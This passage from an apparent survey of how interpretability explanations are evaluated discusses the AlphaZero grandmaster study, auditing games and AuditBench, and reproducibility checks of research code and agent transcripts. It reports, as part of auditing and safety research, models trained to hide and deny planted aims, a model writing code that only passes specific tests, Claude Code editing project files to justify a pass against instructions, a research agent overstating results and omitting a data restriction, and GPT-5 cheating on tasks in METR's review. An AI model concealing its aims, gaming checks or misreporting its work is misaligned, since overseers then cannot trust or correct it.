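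*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found the same problem with ratings of legal reasoning. Its three model judges agreed on comprehensiveness far more than its three human annotators did (0.41 compared with 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The models may share tendencies that people don't have. But the annotators agreed so little with each other that their average was also a poor standard, and even a perfect judge might not have matched it closely.

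Researchers usually validate a model judge by having a few people score a sample with the same instructions as the model. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), three researchers did this for explanations of image classifications, using nine criteria. Their screen showed in green or red whether each classification was correct. This could easily have influenced their ratings, since people may find an explanation more convincing when they know the answer was right.

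Human raters can also miss what the original neuron scores missed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most human studies of neuron descriptions only test whether the description matches the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. People who see 40 texts with years in them will approve the description "years", just as GPT-4 would, and never see the other 160. The paper proposes a way to choose more informative inputs for each rater, so that a study can cover the rest of the neuron's activation range without costing too much.

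The choice of human judge matters too. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert who had assessed explanations of a system that classifies the outcomes of human rights cases. On whether the highlighted passages were sufficient, most of the models agreed with the expert at a level usually called fair (κ between 0.2 and 0.4), though this figure is unreliable because it rests on only 30 documents. The expert's judgements were stable from one explanation to the next, while the language models often disagreed about the same document.

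## Experts who have to use an explanation

The legal expert in the human rights study read and assessed explanations. A harder test is to give experts an explanation they need for a task and count how often they succeed. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. In one test, chess grandmasters tried to learn from a program that plays better than they do. In another, teams of researchers searched a language model for an aim their colleagues had trained it to hide.

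### Extracting ideas from a chess program

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries sequences of moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

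They represent a concept as a list of weights *v*, one for each activation in a layer of the network. To find one, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse line from the same search. If the preferred line carries out a plan, the concept behind the plan should be more strongly present along it. So they look for weights that satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

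where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and the worse line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values of (0.9, 0.2) on the preferred line and (0.4, 0.3) on the worse one. Weights of (1, 0) give 0.9 and 0.4, so the condition holds. Among all the weights that work, the method picks those with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero. (The condition as printed also holds if every weight is zero, so the researchers presumably required some gap between the two sides.) For plans that prevent something, they reverse the inequality.

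The researchers focused on positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in its training chose different moves, because an idea learned so late is likely to be complicated. The method still produced many useless concepts, including some that applied to only one position, so they filtered the concepts twice.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by teachability. For each concept, they collected positions that exemplify it and found an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20 per cent of the moves. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved significantly less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

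The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each *v* from patterns of activation that occur in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns that occur in AlphaZero's own games:

novelty = error with patterns from human games − error with patterns from AlphaZero's games.

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive however many patterns they used, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. A high novelty score means that a concept is hard to build from positions in human games. Grandmasters could still know the idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

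### Testing the grandmasters

The method doesn't describe concepts in words, so the explanation consisted of example positions with AlphaZero's moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Working at home, they spent two hours choosing moves in a set of puzzles and an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions, then had two hours for new puzzles based on the same concepts.

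Each player worked on three or four concepts, attempting four puzzles per concept before the lesson and about four after it. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave a wrong reason for it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
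| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The paper gives the gains as 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. The last figure should be 9 if the fourth player really had 15 puzzles. The earlier version reports a final score of 44 per cent for this player, which fits 7 correct out of 16 puzzles.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the cover around Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

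Another concept involved playing for space when behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of these puzzles before the lesson. Afterwards, the same player rejected AlphaZero's quiet pawn move in a new position because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material.

### Four players and no control group

All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if gains and losses were equally likely. Schut and colleagues also found that scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero.

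That standard error looks wrong. The players solved 11 more puzzles in total, and no way of dividing that gain among eight rises, three ties and two falls gives a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. It is probably not luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, so nobody else can redo the calculation.

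The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. No grandmaster took the second test without the lesson, or after a lesson on unrelated positions. The players may have learned the concepts, or may have noticed that AlphaZero's solutions tend to be slow and surprising and started looking for moves of that kind. Some of the new puzzles may also have been easier, because a random split of only four puzzles per concept can easily be uneven.

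Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility and reply that top players search for non-obvious moves all the time. That may limit the effect, but the first player's rise from zero to five could easily include some of it. The researchers used the right control for the AI student, since they also trained one on random positions. They could have run a similar control for people without recruiting more grandmasters, by having each player study solutions for half of the concepts and then try new puzzles from all of them. If scores had risen as much on the concepts a player had not studied, the player would have learned a general lesson.

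It is also hard to tell whether someone has learned a concept that nobody can state. Schut and colleagues describe one of their concepts as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. Players scored by choosing the move that AlphaZero would play, so the study measured something close to forward simulation. AlphaZero is so strong that matching its moves probably also means playing better chess, but the study did not test whether anyone played better afterwards. The researchers call their results a proof of concept, which is about as much as a study of four players can support.

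### Searching a model for a hidden aim

Researchers in the chess study could mark answers against AlphaZero's move, but nobody knew the true concept. In an auditing game, the organisers know the whole answer because they train a model to have a concealed behaviour, which investigators then try to find. Towers and colleagues similarly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on known goals, but their participants chose from a list of four, while auditors have no list. The auditors' task is also close to the real work of checking a model before its release.

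Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, systems that grade a language model's answers during training, and they had also trained it not to reveal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators discovered the aim.

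Three successes out of four show that people can find a concealed aim, but they give little evidence of how much interpretability tools contributed, because the game also involved techniques that require only control over the text a model receives. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may bring out things it has learned not to mention as an assistant. To separate the contributions, researchers would need many games that differ only in the tools available, and people can't play the same game twice because they know the answer after the first round.

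Anthropic built AI agents to carry out alignment audits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of them holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* turns the game into a benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies on chats that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each copy to deny its behaviour, using either a more thorough or a less thorough method. This makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

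The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each condition it had one additional tool. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a language model judged that one of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with every tool, so each tool's usefulness could be measured as

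gain = success rate with the tool − success rate with chat alone.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator has begun, with many automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
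| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools need only text. A second language model writes a varied set of prompts, and the agent receives all the results. Steering towards honesty shifts the model's activations in a direction that the researchers derived from honest and dishonest answers. This steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

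Five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training in denial. On models that had learned from chats, with the same training in denial, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the more thorough training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the best of the five tools.

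A single success can therefore be misleading. One group of models expressed scepticism whenever a user discussed a specific law on AI. On the easiest version, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two text-only tools. A paper that compared sparse autoencoders only with chat would make a convincing case for them, but would miss that these other tools did better.

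The comparison was not entirely even. The sparse autoencoder and activation oracle tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, while the agent could tell the second language model what kinds of prompts to write for the text-only tools. Part of the text-only tools' advantage may come from better prompts rather than from reading text instead of activations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues put considerable work into filtering the output of the interpretability tools.

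Some of the failures were due to the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder correctly showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a human expert might have recognised the clue. The benchmark measures how useful a tool is to this agent, so its ranking may not hold for people or more capable agents.

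Every model in *AuditBench* also had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would flag a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag the two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

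### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Planting a behaviour gives researchers a known answer, but it may also leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. If a company trains a model on thousands of examples about one topic just before an audit, signs of that topic may appear in the model's activations even when the conversation is about something else. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed gradually. In their results, having the model continue raw text succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest models, probably because these models had learned from documents and could easily produce similar ones.

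Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They gave small language models, with about 1 billion parameters, three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all versions showed it about equally often, because a quirk that appears more often could be easier to find for that reason alone.

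Six of the methods added the quirk after the model's ordinary training, as most earlier work had done. For the seventh, which the researchers consider more realistic, they repeated a stage of the original training with some of the data altered, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. They then applied four interpretability techniques, including activation oracles and steering.

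The techniques' success at revealing a quirk varied greatly with how it had been planted, so a tool's success rate on planted behaviours clearly depends on more than the tool. The realistic method often made quirks harder to find than other methods did. Quirks were generally much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another quirky model's answers. Otherwise, no ranking of the methods held across all the quirks, models and techniques. The models were tiny and the quirks harmless, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a large model that hides a serious fault.

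### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that arose on their own. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model look for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused that behaviour.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a line of code that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the result is between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma misstated the range, for instance as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused it.

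The next test was whether the tools helped an investigator predict the results of such experiments. The investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. In some conditions, Opus could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text.

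None of the tools led to more accurate predictions than reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. They had good reason to want the tools to work, since Karvonen led the work that introduced activation oracles and his three co-authors helped develop the natural-language autoencoder.

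They attribute the contrast with planted behaviours to what the investigator has to look for. Researchers have trained models to give clues about a secret word without saying it. An investigator can find the word by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. In the coding example, the words "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so a tool that reports them adds nothing. The investigator needs to know that the names caused the error, and the tools rarely provided that kind of information. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause and its effect for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

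One defence of the tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had done this, and found that Opus could guess the cause of the model's behaviour in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool had led researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with answers in the original language. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools help researchers find hypotheses, but they show that this use also needs a baseline.

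The experiment has limits. Investigators could not edit the prompt or change the model's activations, because either would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This ruled out steering and similar methods. Some of the results may be impossible to predict, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been. Anyone who can run the model can also just try the edit, so they don't need an interpretability tool to predict behaviours like these.

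Developers most want such tools for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test but didn't mention it. Nobody has a known answer to check the tool against in these cases. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on behaviours with a known cause is a bad sign for these harder cases. A tool that reads activations could still do better on them, because the conversation may contain no clue.

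## Publishing code, calculations and agent recordings

A careful reader can find problems in a paper but usually needs more than the paper to resolve them. With the right files, some of the doubts about the studies in earlier sections would take minutes to settle. The grandmasters' individual answers would show whether the standard error in the chess study is right, and the original survey form would show which decision tree the participants in the study by Qian and colleagues read.

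### What an outsider needs

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary audit of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors first fix the exact version of the model, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the random seeds, the hardware, the version of the code and the evaluation texts. If their results differ from the published ones, they can rule out an accidental difference in the set-up as the cause.

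Outsiders need more than this when the explanation concerns an agent, or when people took part in the test.

| What researchers publish | What an outsider can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Code and software versions | Check that the program does what the paper describes, and run it again |
| Model weights | Try new inputs, change parts of the network, or scramble it as a control |
| Random seeds | Repeat a run, then change the seed to see whether the result was luck |
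| Data and test inputs | See which cases the researchers used and which they left out |
| Intermediate calculations | Recompute the final figures, or summarise them in another way |
| Full recordings of an agent | Count how often a claim about its behaviour holds, and how often it fails |
| Study materials | See what participants saw, and put the same questions to other people |
| Anonymised answers | Redo the statistics and test for effects that the researchers did not report |

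A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as a network's starting weights. If an agent's heat maps highlight enemies when researchers train it with one seed, but not with nine others, the finding is true of that one agent, and readers can infer little from it about other agents trained the same way.

Code can settle questions that a paper leaves unclear. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that runs interpretability experiments. In one experiment, a "teacher" model with unsafe habits gave advice on laboratory work, and a filter kept only the safe answers. A "student" model trained on these answers responded unsafely to 48.6 per cent of test questions, compared with 20.3 per cent before training. In the main text, the teacher is a version of Qwen3.5-9B, the same model as the student, but in the appendix it is a version of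 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The difference matters because the standard form of this experiment starts both models from the same base. A reader with the training script could check which description is right.

Intermediate calculations matter most when researchers could reasonably summarise them in several ways. In activation patching, a common way to find the components behind a behaviour, researchers run the model on a text and on a corrupted copy. For the heart-attack model, the copy would replace the key symptoms with others. They then run the copy again, but give one component *k* the activation it had for the original text:

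effect of *k* = *F*(corrupted copy with *k* restored) − *F*(corrupted copy).

Here *F* could be the model's score for "urgent" minus its score for "not urgent", or the probability of "urgent". Lan and colleagues warn that this choice can change which components seem most important.

Suppose the researchers test two components on two patients. For one patient, the corrupted copy has a score difference of −1. Restoring component A raises it to 1, and restoring B does nothing. For the other patient, the difference is −6. Restoring B raises it to −2, and restoring A does nothing. On average, A raises the difference by 1 and B raises it by 2, so B looks more important. We can also convert each difference into a probability:

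probability of "urgent" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference)).

Now A raises the probability by 0.23 on average and B by only 0.06, so A looks more important. A reader needs the results for each patient, not just the final ranking, to make both calculations and see why they give different answers.

### Three frames of an agent and an enemy

Suppose a paper on Ms. Pac-Man shows three frames from a game, each with a heat map that is bright around a ghost. The caption reads "The agent looks at ghosts when they come close."

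From the three frames alone, a reader can check that the bright area covers the ghost and that the ghost is close to the player. She may also notice something else under the bright area, such as a pellet or a junction in the maze. But she can't tell how the researchers chose the frames, so she learns only that the pattern occurred at least three times.

A whole recording would let the reader check whether the heat map highlights ghosts more often when they are close to the player. Suppose the recording has 3,000 frames, with a ghost close to the player in 400 of them. The heat map highlights the close ghost in 90 of those 400 frames and a ghost in 585 of the other 2,600, which is 22.5 per cent in both cases. The three published frames are real, but the agent's map is no more likely to highlight a ghost when it is close. To count this quickly, the reader needs a log with the position of every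 object, the agent's action and the heat map for each frame. With only a video, she would have to label the frames by hand.

A recording is even more important for claims that something does not happen. Wells and Bednarz report that Greydanus and colleagues used heat maps to conclude that their Ms. Pac-Man agent was not tracking the ghosts. Three frames could not support that conclusion, however they were chosen, because the agent might have tracked the ghosts in all the others.

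Even a complete recording can mislead, because a network that seems to respond to nearby ghosts may instead be responding to the parts of the maze where ghosts tend to come close. Atrey and colleagues could tell these two explanations apart in Amidar only by moving the enemies.

To do the same for Ms. Pac-Man, the reader needs the agent's weights and a version of the game in which she can place the ghosts. She could then move a ghost closer, changing nothing else, and check whether the map gets brighter. She could also check whether the agent turns away, which the caption implies but a heat map can't show. With only the weights, she could still paint over a ghost, but the resulting screen might never occur in play.

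### How often the code was public

Readers of early work on explaining reinforcement-learning agents could rarely make such checks. Of the 25 papers from 2017 to 2019 that Wells and Bednarz reviewed, only four linked to their code. Wells and Bednarz suggest that some researchers saw little use in sharing code for small demonstrations, and that intellectual property rules may have prevented others from sharing theirs. The count is old and covers one small area, so it is a poor guide to how often researchers share code today.

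The study of goals in Ms. Pac-Man was much more open. Towers and colleagues released videos of their agents, the network weights, the code for the goals and explanations, and the anonymised survey answers. Anyone who doubts their finding that participants' backgrounds did not predict accuracy can run a better regression on those answers.

### An AI system that re-runs research

Public code may fail to run or give different results from those in the paper. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system to check this for research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They argue that reviewers who read only the write-up judge how appealing the story is rather than whether it is true.

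Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on the coding agent Claude Code. It receives a project's plan, code, data and report, along with a guide to the code, and goes through a checklist of yes-or-no items:

- **Coherence** covers whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the effects are large enough to matter. The researchers must also justify their main choices and report error bars or statistical tests.
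- **Reproducibility** covers whether the code runs and computes what it should, and whether an outsider can restore the software and data. A new run has to give results within 5 per cent of the originals and support the same conclusions.
- **Generalisability** covers whether the finding holds for at least one example in another model and for at least one new input. If the project introduces a method, the method also has to work on a similar task.

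The system repeats the experiments without access to the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions or work backwards from the published numbers. A separate agent then compares the new results with the old ones.

Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 projects. Ten were published work by human researchers, and an AI research agent produced the other 20 for this study. Half of those 20 repeated known findings, and half explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Three of the paper's authors assessed the projects with the same checklists, one author per project.

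More than 90 per cent of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence item. An AI agent produced 20 of the projects, so these overall rates are weak evidence about published research. None of the AI-written projects passed the item on error bars and statistical tests, while six of the ten human projects did. The human projects had problems too. One repository, for a method that removes a concept from a language model, lacked the code for two sets of tests described in the paper, including tests of whether the method resists attack.

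A rerun can reveal problems that are very hard to see in a report. One AI-written project on how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its explanation, but the rerun gave 0.72. The figures differed because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not mentioned this in its report. The human assessor had missed this omission.

### How far to trust the system's verdicts

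On average, MechEvalAgent found 2.83 reproducibility issues, 1.57 coherence issues and 0.17 generalisability issues per project that the human assessor had missed. These averages imply about 137 issues over 30 projects, but Bai and colleagues elsewhere give the total as 51 and don't explain the difference, so the exact figures are best treated with caution.

Some of the extra issues are also minor. One item is whether a block of code merely repeats another. The system often failed projects for repeated code that people accepted, and it agreed with them on this item in only 30 to 40 per cent of projects, which leaves roughly 20 disagreements. Most of these were probably about untidy code rather than false claims.

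The system found 67 of the 87 failures that the human assessors found. One of the 20 it missed concerned a neuron in a project on instructions in several languages. The report presented +0.13 as the neuron's support value for the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone.

The system's verdicts matched the human ones for 89.4 per cent of items when an item counted as a failure only if at least two of the system's three runs failed it. But only 87 of the roughly 620 human verdicts across the 30 projects were failures, so passing every item would have matched about 86 per cent of them. The system found 77 per cent of the failures that people had found, which is a more informative measure.

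Running the code clearly helped. A version of the system that could read the code but not run it, and another that could read only the report, each agreed with people far less often, about 45 per cent of the time on average. Both marked far too many items as failures, so someone who passed every item would have agreed with people more often.

The three runs usually gave the same verdict, but not always, and the items on code quality were the least stable. Bai and colleagues had originally counted an item as failed if any of the three runs failed it, and agreement was then only a little above 80 per cent. That rule lets random errors build up. If each run wrongly fails a good item 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the three does so is

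1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent.

The chance that at least two do is about 0.7 per cent. Majority voting therefore removes most random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the system makes every time.

Bai and colleagues attribute some of the instability to vague checklist items and some to Claude Code, which tended to avoid negative verdicts and used ambiguities to pass projects. In early trials, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The researchers then restricted its access to the files and tracked all changes. Anyone using such a system needs to keep an untouched copy of the project, because the audit may destroy evidence.

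The assessors were also judging their own system. They rated its explanations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but independent experts might have given lower ratings. Each project had only one assessor, so we don't know how often two assessors would have agreed.

The system's main advantage is speed. It took less than half an hour for most AI-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones, while people needed an average of 2.2 hours per project overall and 3.35 hours for human-written ones. This makes it practical to check many more projects and have people examine the failures it reports. A pass is less informative. For example, the similar scores that Heap and colleagues found for trained and random networks might reproduce perfectly and still not show that an autoencoder had found anything the network learned.

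### Testing a claim without its code

If the original code contains a mistake, running it again will usually repeat the mistake. A new experiment on the same claim gives a more independent check. Wang and colleagues tried this with claims from 16 recent papers on nine topics. They gave each claim to Mechanist, Claude Code and an older system called AI Scientist. Each system had to design and run its own experiment without access to the paper or its code.

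Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the 48 attempts. They considered whether the data were sufficient and properly separated, whether the design suited the claim, whether the system ran the experiment as specified, and whether the results supported its conclusions.

The human experts gave Mechanist between 83.3 and 92.2 per cent on the four criteria, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code and 31 to 38 points above AI Scientist. The language models also ranked Mechanist first, but by smaller margins. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts are better at noticing subtle errors of method. In one experiment, for example, Mechanist used the required technique but Claude Code substituted another.

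These percentages rate the quality of each system's experiments, so they help compare the systems but don't show how many of the 16 claims held up. An attempt that contradicted the original paper could still score high if it included a plausible explanation for the difference.

Mechanist may also have had an unfair advantage. It draws on a database of the methods and findings of about 13,000 interpretability studies. If any of the 16 papers were in it, Mechanist could have looked up how the original researchers had tested the claim. The description of the test does not mention removing them. Wang and colleagues promise to publish the papers' titles, which would help others check whether the database included them.

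### A public record of checks

Somebody who repeats an experiment and gets a different result often has nowhere to report it except a forum comment. Lan and colleagues give the example of a LessWrong commenter who re-examined a well-known explanation of how a small language model works out who receives something in a sentence. Using a stricter test, the commenter recovered only a fraction of the original effect. A researcher who reads only the published paper would never see this result.

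Contradictory findings can also go unresolved for years. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn the operations of a mathematical group. A third study, in 2025, found that both explanations were partly right and that the two studies could not be compared because their methods differed.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post repeated experiments, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. Each would have a page with its code and evidence. Users would link every claim to the plots and assumptions it depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would warn everyone following the claim. Over time, experts could turn recurring lessons into short guidelines for auditors, such as also running every method on a random network.

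Lan and colleagues answer several objections. One is that practical success is enough, so nobody needs to audit the explanation behind a change to a model's activations if the change improves the model's behaviour. They reply that someone still has to define success, and that a method can do well on a benchmark but fail in conditions the benchmark leaves out. This is a good reply for medical uses, where such failures are dangerous, but it has less force for a developer who only wants a better chatbot and can measure the improvement directly.

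Lan and colleagues want only minimal requirements, each with a stated reason, which users could revise or remove. This responds to possible worries that standards would discourage new ideas, or that the field is too young and changes too quickly for them. They compare their requirements to the reporting rules for microarray experiments in biology, which specify what other scientists need to know to interpret and repeat the work. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

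It is less clear who would check published work. Researchers build careers on new papers and get little credit for checking old ones. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews would help, as they do for programmers who answer questions online. They have not yet tested the platform or recruited users. Automated reruns would reduce the effort, but Bai and colleagues' experience suggests that even a detailed checklist leaves much room for disagreement.

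### Transcripts of language-model agents

The recording of an agent built on a language model is a transcript. A full transcript contains the instructions and data the agent received, the text it wrote, the commands it ran and the results. Some also include the reasoning the model wrote before acting.

Transcripts are good evidence of what an agent did. In one AI-written project that Bai and colleagues checked, the agent reported that its results "strongly" supported the explanation it was testing, and a reader with only the report would have had no reason to doubt this. But the agent's log showed that the circuit it had found retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, which is worse than retaining none.

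The log can also show that an agent was not at fault. In another project, the human assessor criticised the agent for switching to a different model without justification, but the code was written to switch only if the original model failed to load.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a larger use of such records. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models, had another AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review detected many cases of cheating on tasks and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not performing badly on purpose. The cheating is easier to check, because the commands in a transcript can confirm it. The conclusion about deliberate poor performance depends more on whether the model's written reasoning reflects what it was really doing.

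An agent's stated reason for an action is an explanation like any other and may be unfaithful. Suppose an agent deletes a folder and writes, "I am removing these files because the disk is almost full." The transcript proves that the agent deleted the folder and wrote the sentence, and it may also show that the disk was almost full. But the agent might have deleted the folder even if the disk had had plenty of space, perhaps because an earlier message called the files temporary.

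An outsider could test the stated reason by restarting the agent just before the deletion, 30 times with the disk almost full and 30 times with it half empty, keeping everything else the same. If the agent deletes the folder in 24 runs with the almost full disk and 23 with the half-empty one, the stated reason is probably wrong. If it deletes the folder in only 3 of the half-empty runs, disk space clearly mattered. Many runs are needed because language models usually generate text partly at random, so a single rerun could differ by chance.

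Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a neuron in a translation model. Suppose every doctor in the test sentences is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to all of them could represent the profession or the gender. Only a sentence that separates the two, such as one about a male nurse, can show which. A single transcript has the same limitation, because it contains both the full disk and the message about temporary files.

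To run this test, the outsider needs everything the agent had received up to that point, the exact version of the model, its tools and its settings. A few quoted lines are of little use. If the developer later withdraws the model, nobody else can run the test, even with a perfect transcript.

### Reasons to withhold material

Companies have commercial reasons to keep models and code secret. Wells and Bednarz note that explaining an AI system may expose information a company wants to protect, and that building in explanations costs money. The weights of a leading model are among its developer's most valuable assets, so few developers will publish them just to let others check an explanation. The commercial case for secrecy is much weaker for a small agent trained to play an old video game.

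Privacy is a serious concern for both studies and transcripts. Removing names from the chess study would do little to protect its participants, because an earlier version named all four grandmasters and their answers might reveal which one gave them. The risk is much smaller in a survey of 100 anonymous people. Real conversations with a language model may contain medical details or passwords, and removing these can change how the model responds. Researchers who redact a transcript should rerun the agent on the redacted version and report whether it still behaves the same way.

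Some material could also help people do harm. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to ignore its safety training, and a detailed log of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it. But the same log may be the best evidence of how the attack happened. A developer can remove the dangerous commands from the public version and let a few trusted reviewers read the full log.

The storage needed depends heavily on what researchers save. An Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second makes 54,000 in an hour. At one byte per point, a heat map of 84 by 84 points takes up about 7 kilobytes, so an hour of maps needs less than 400 megabytes before compression. Storage limits therefore don't justify publishing only three frames for such agents.

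For a language model with 64 layers and 8,192 activations in each, however, storing every layer's output at two bytes per activation takes about a megabyte per token, or a gigabyte for a text of 1,000 tokens. Publishing the weights, inputs and code makes more sense, because others can then recompute the activations they need. Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing of the largest models may be too expensive even for someone with full access.

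Open tools let outsiders check a published circuit without writing new software. The methods library that Wang and colleagues built for Mechanist includes code for tracing circuits. One of its methods, ACDC, removes the connections between a network's components one at a time and keeps only those whose removal changes the behaviour. A faster method uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. These tools need access to a model's activations, so they work on models with public weights but not on those that a company offers only through a website. A circuit in an open model is also only weak evidence about a larger, closed one.

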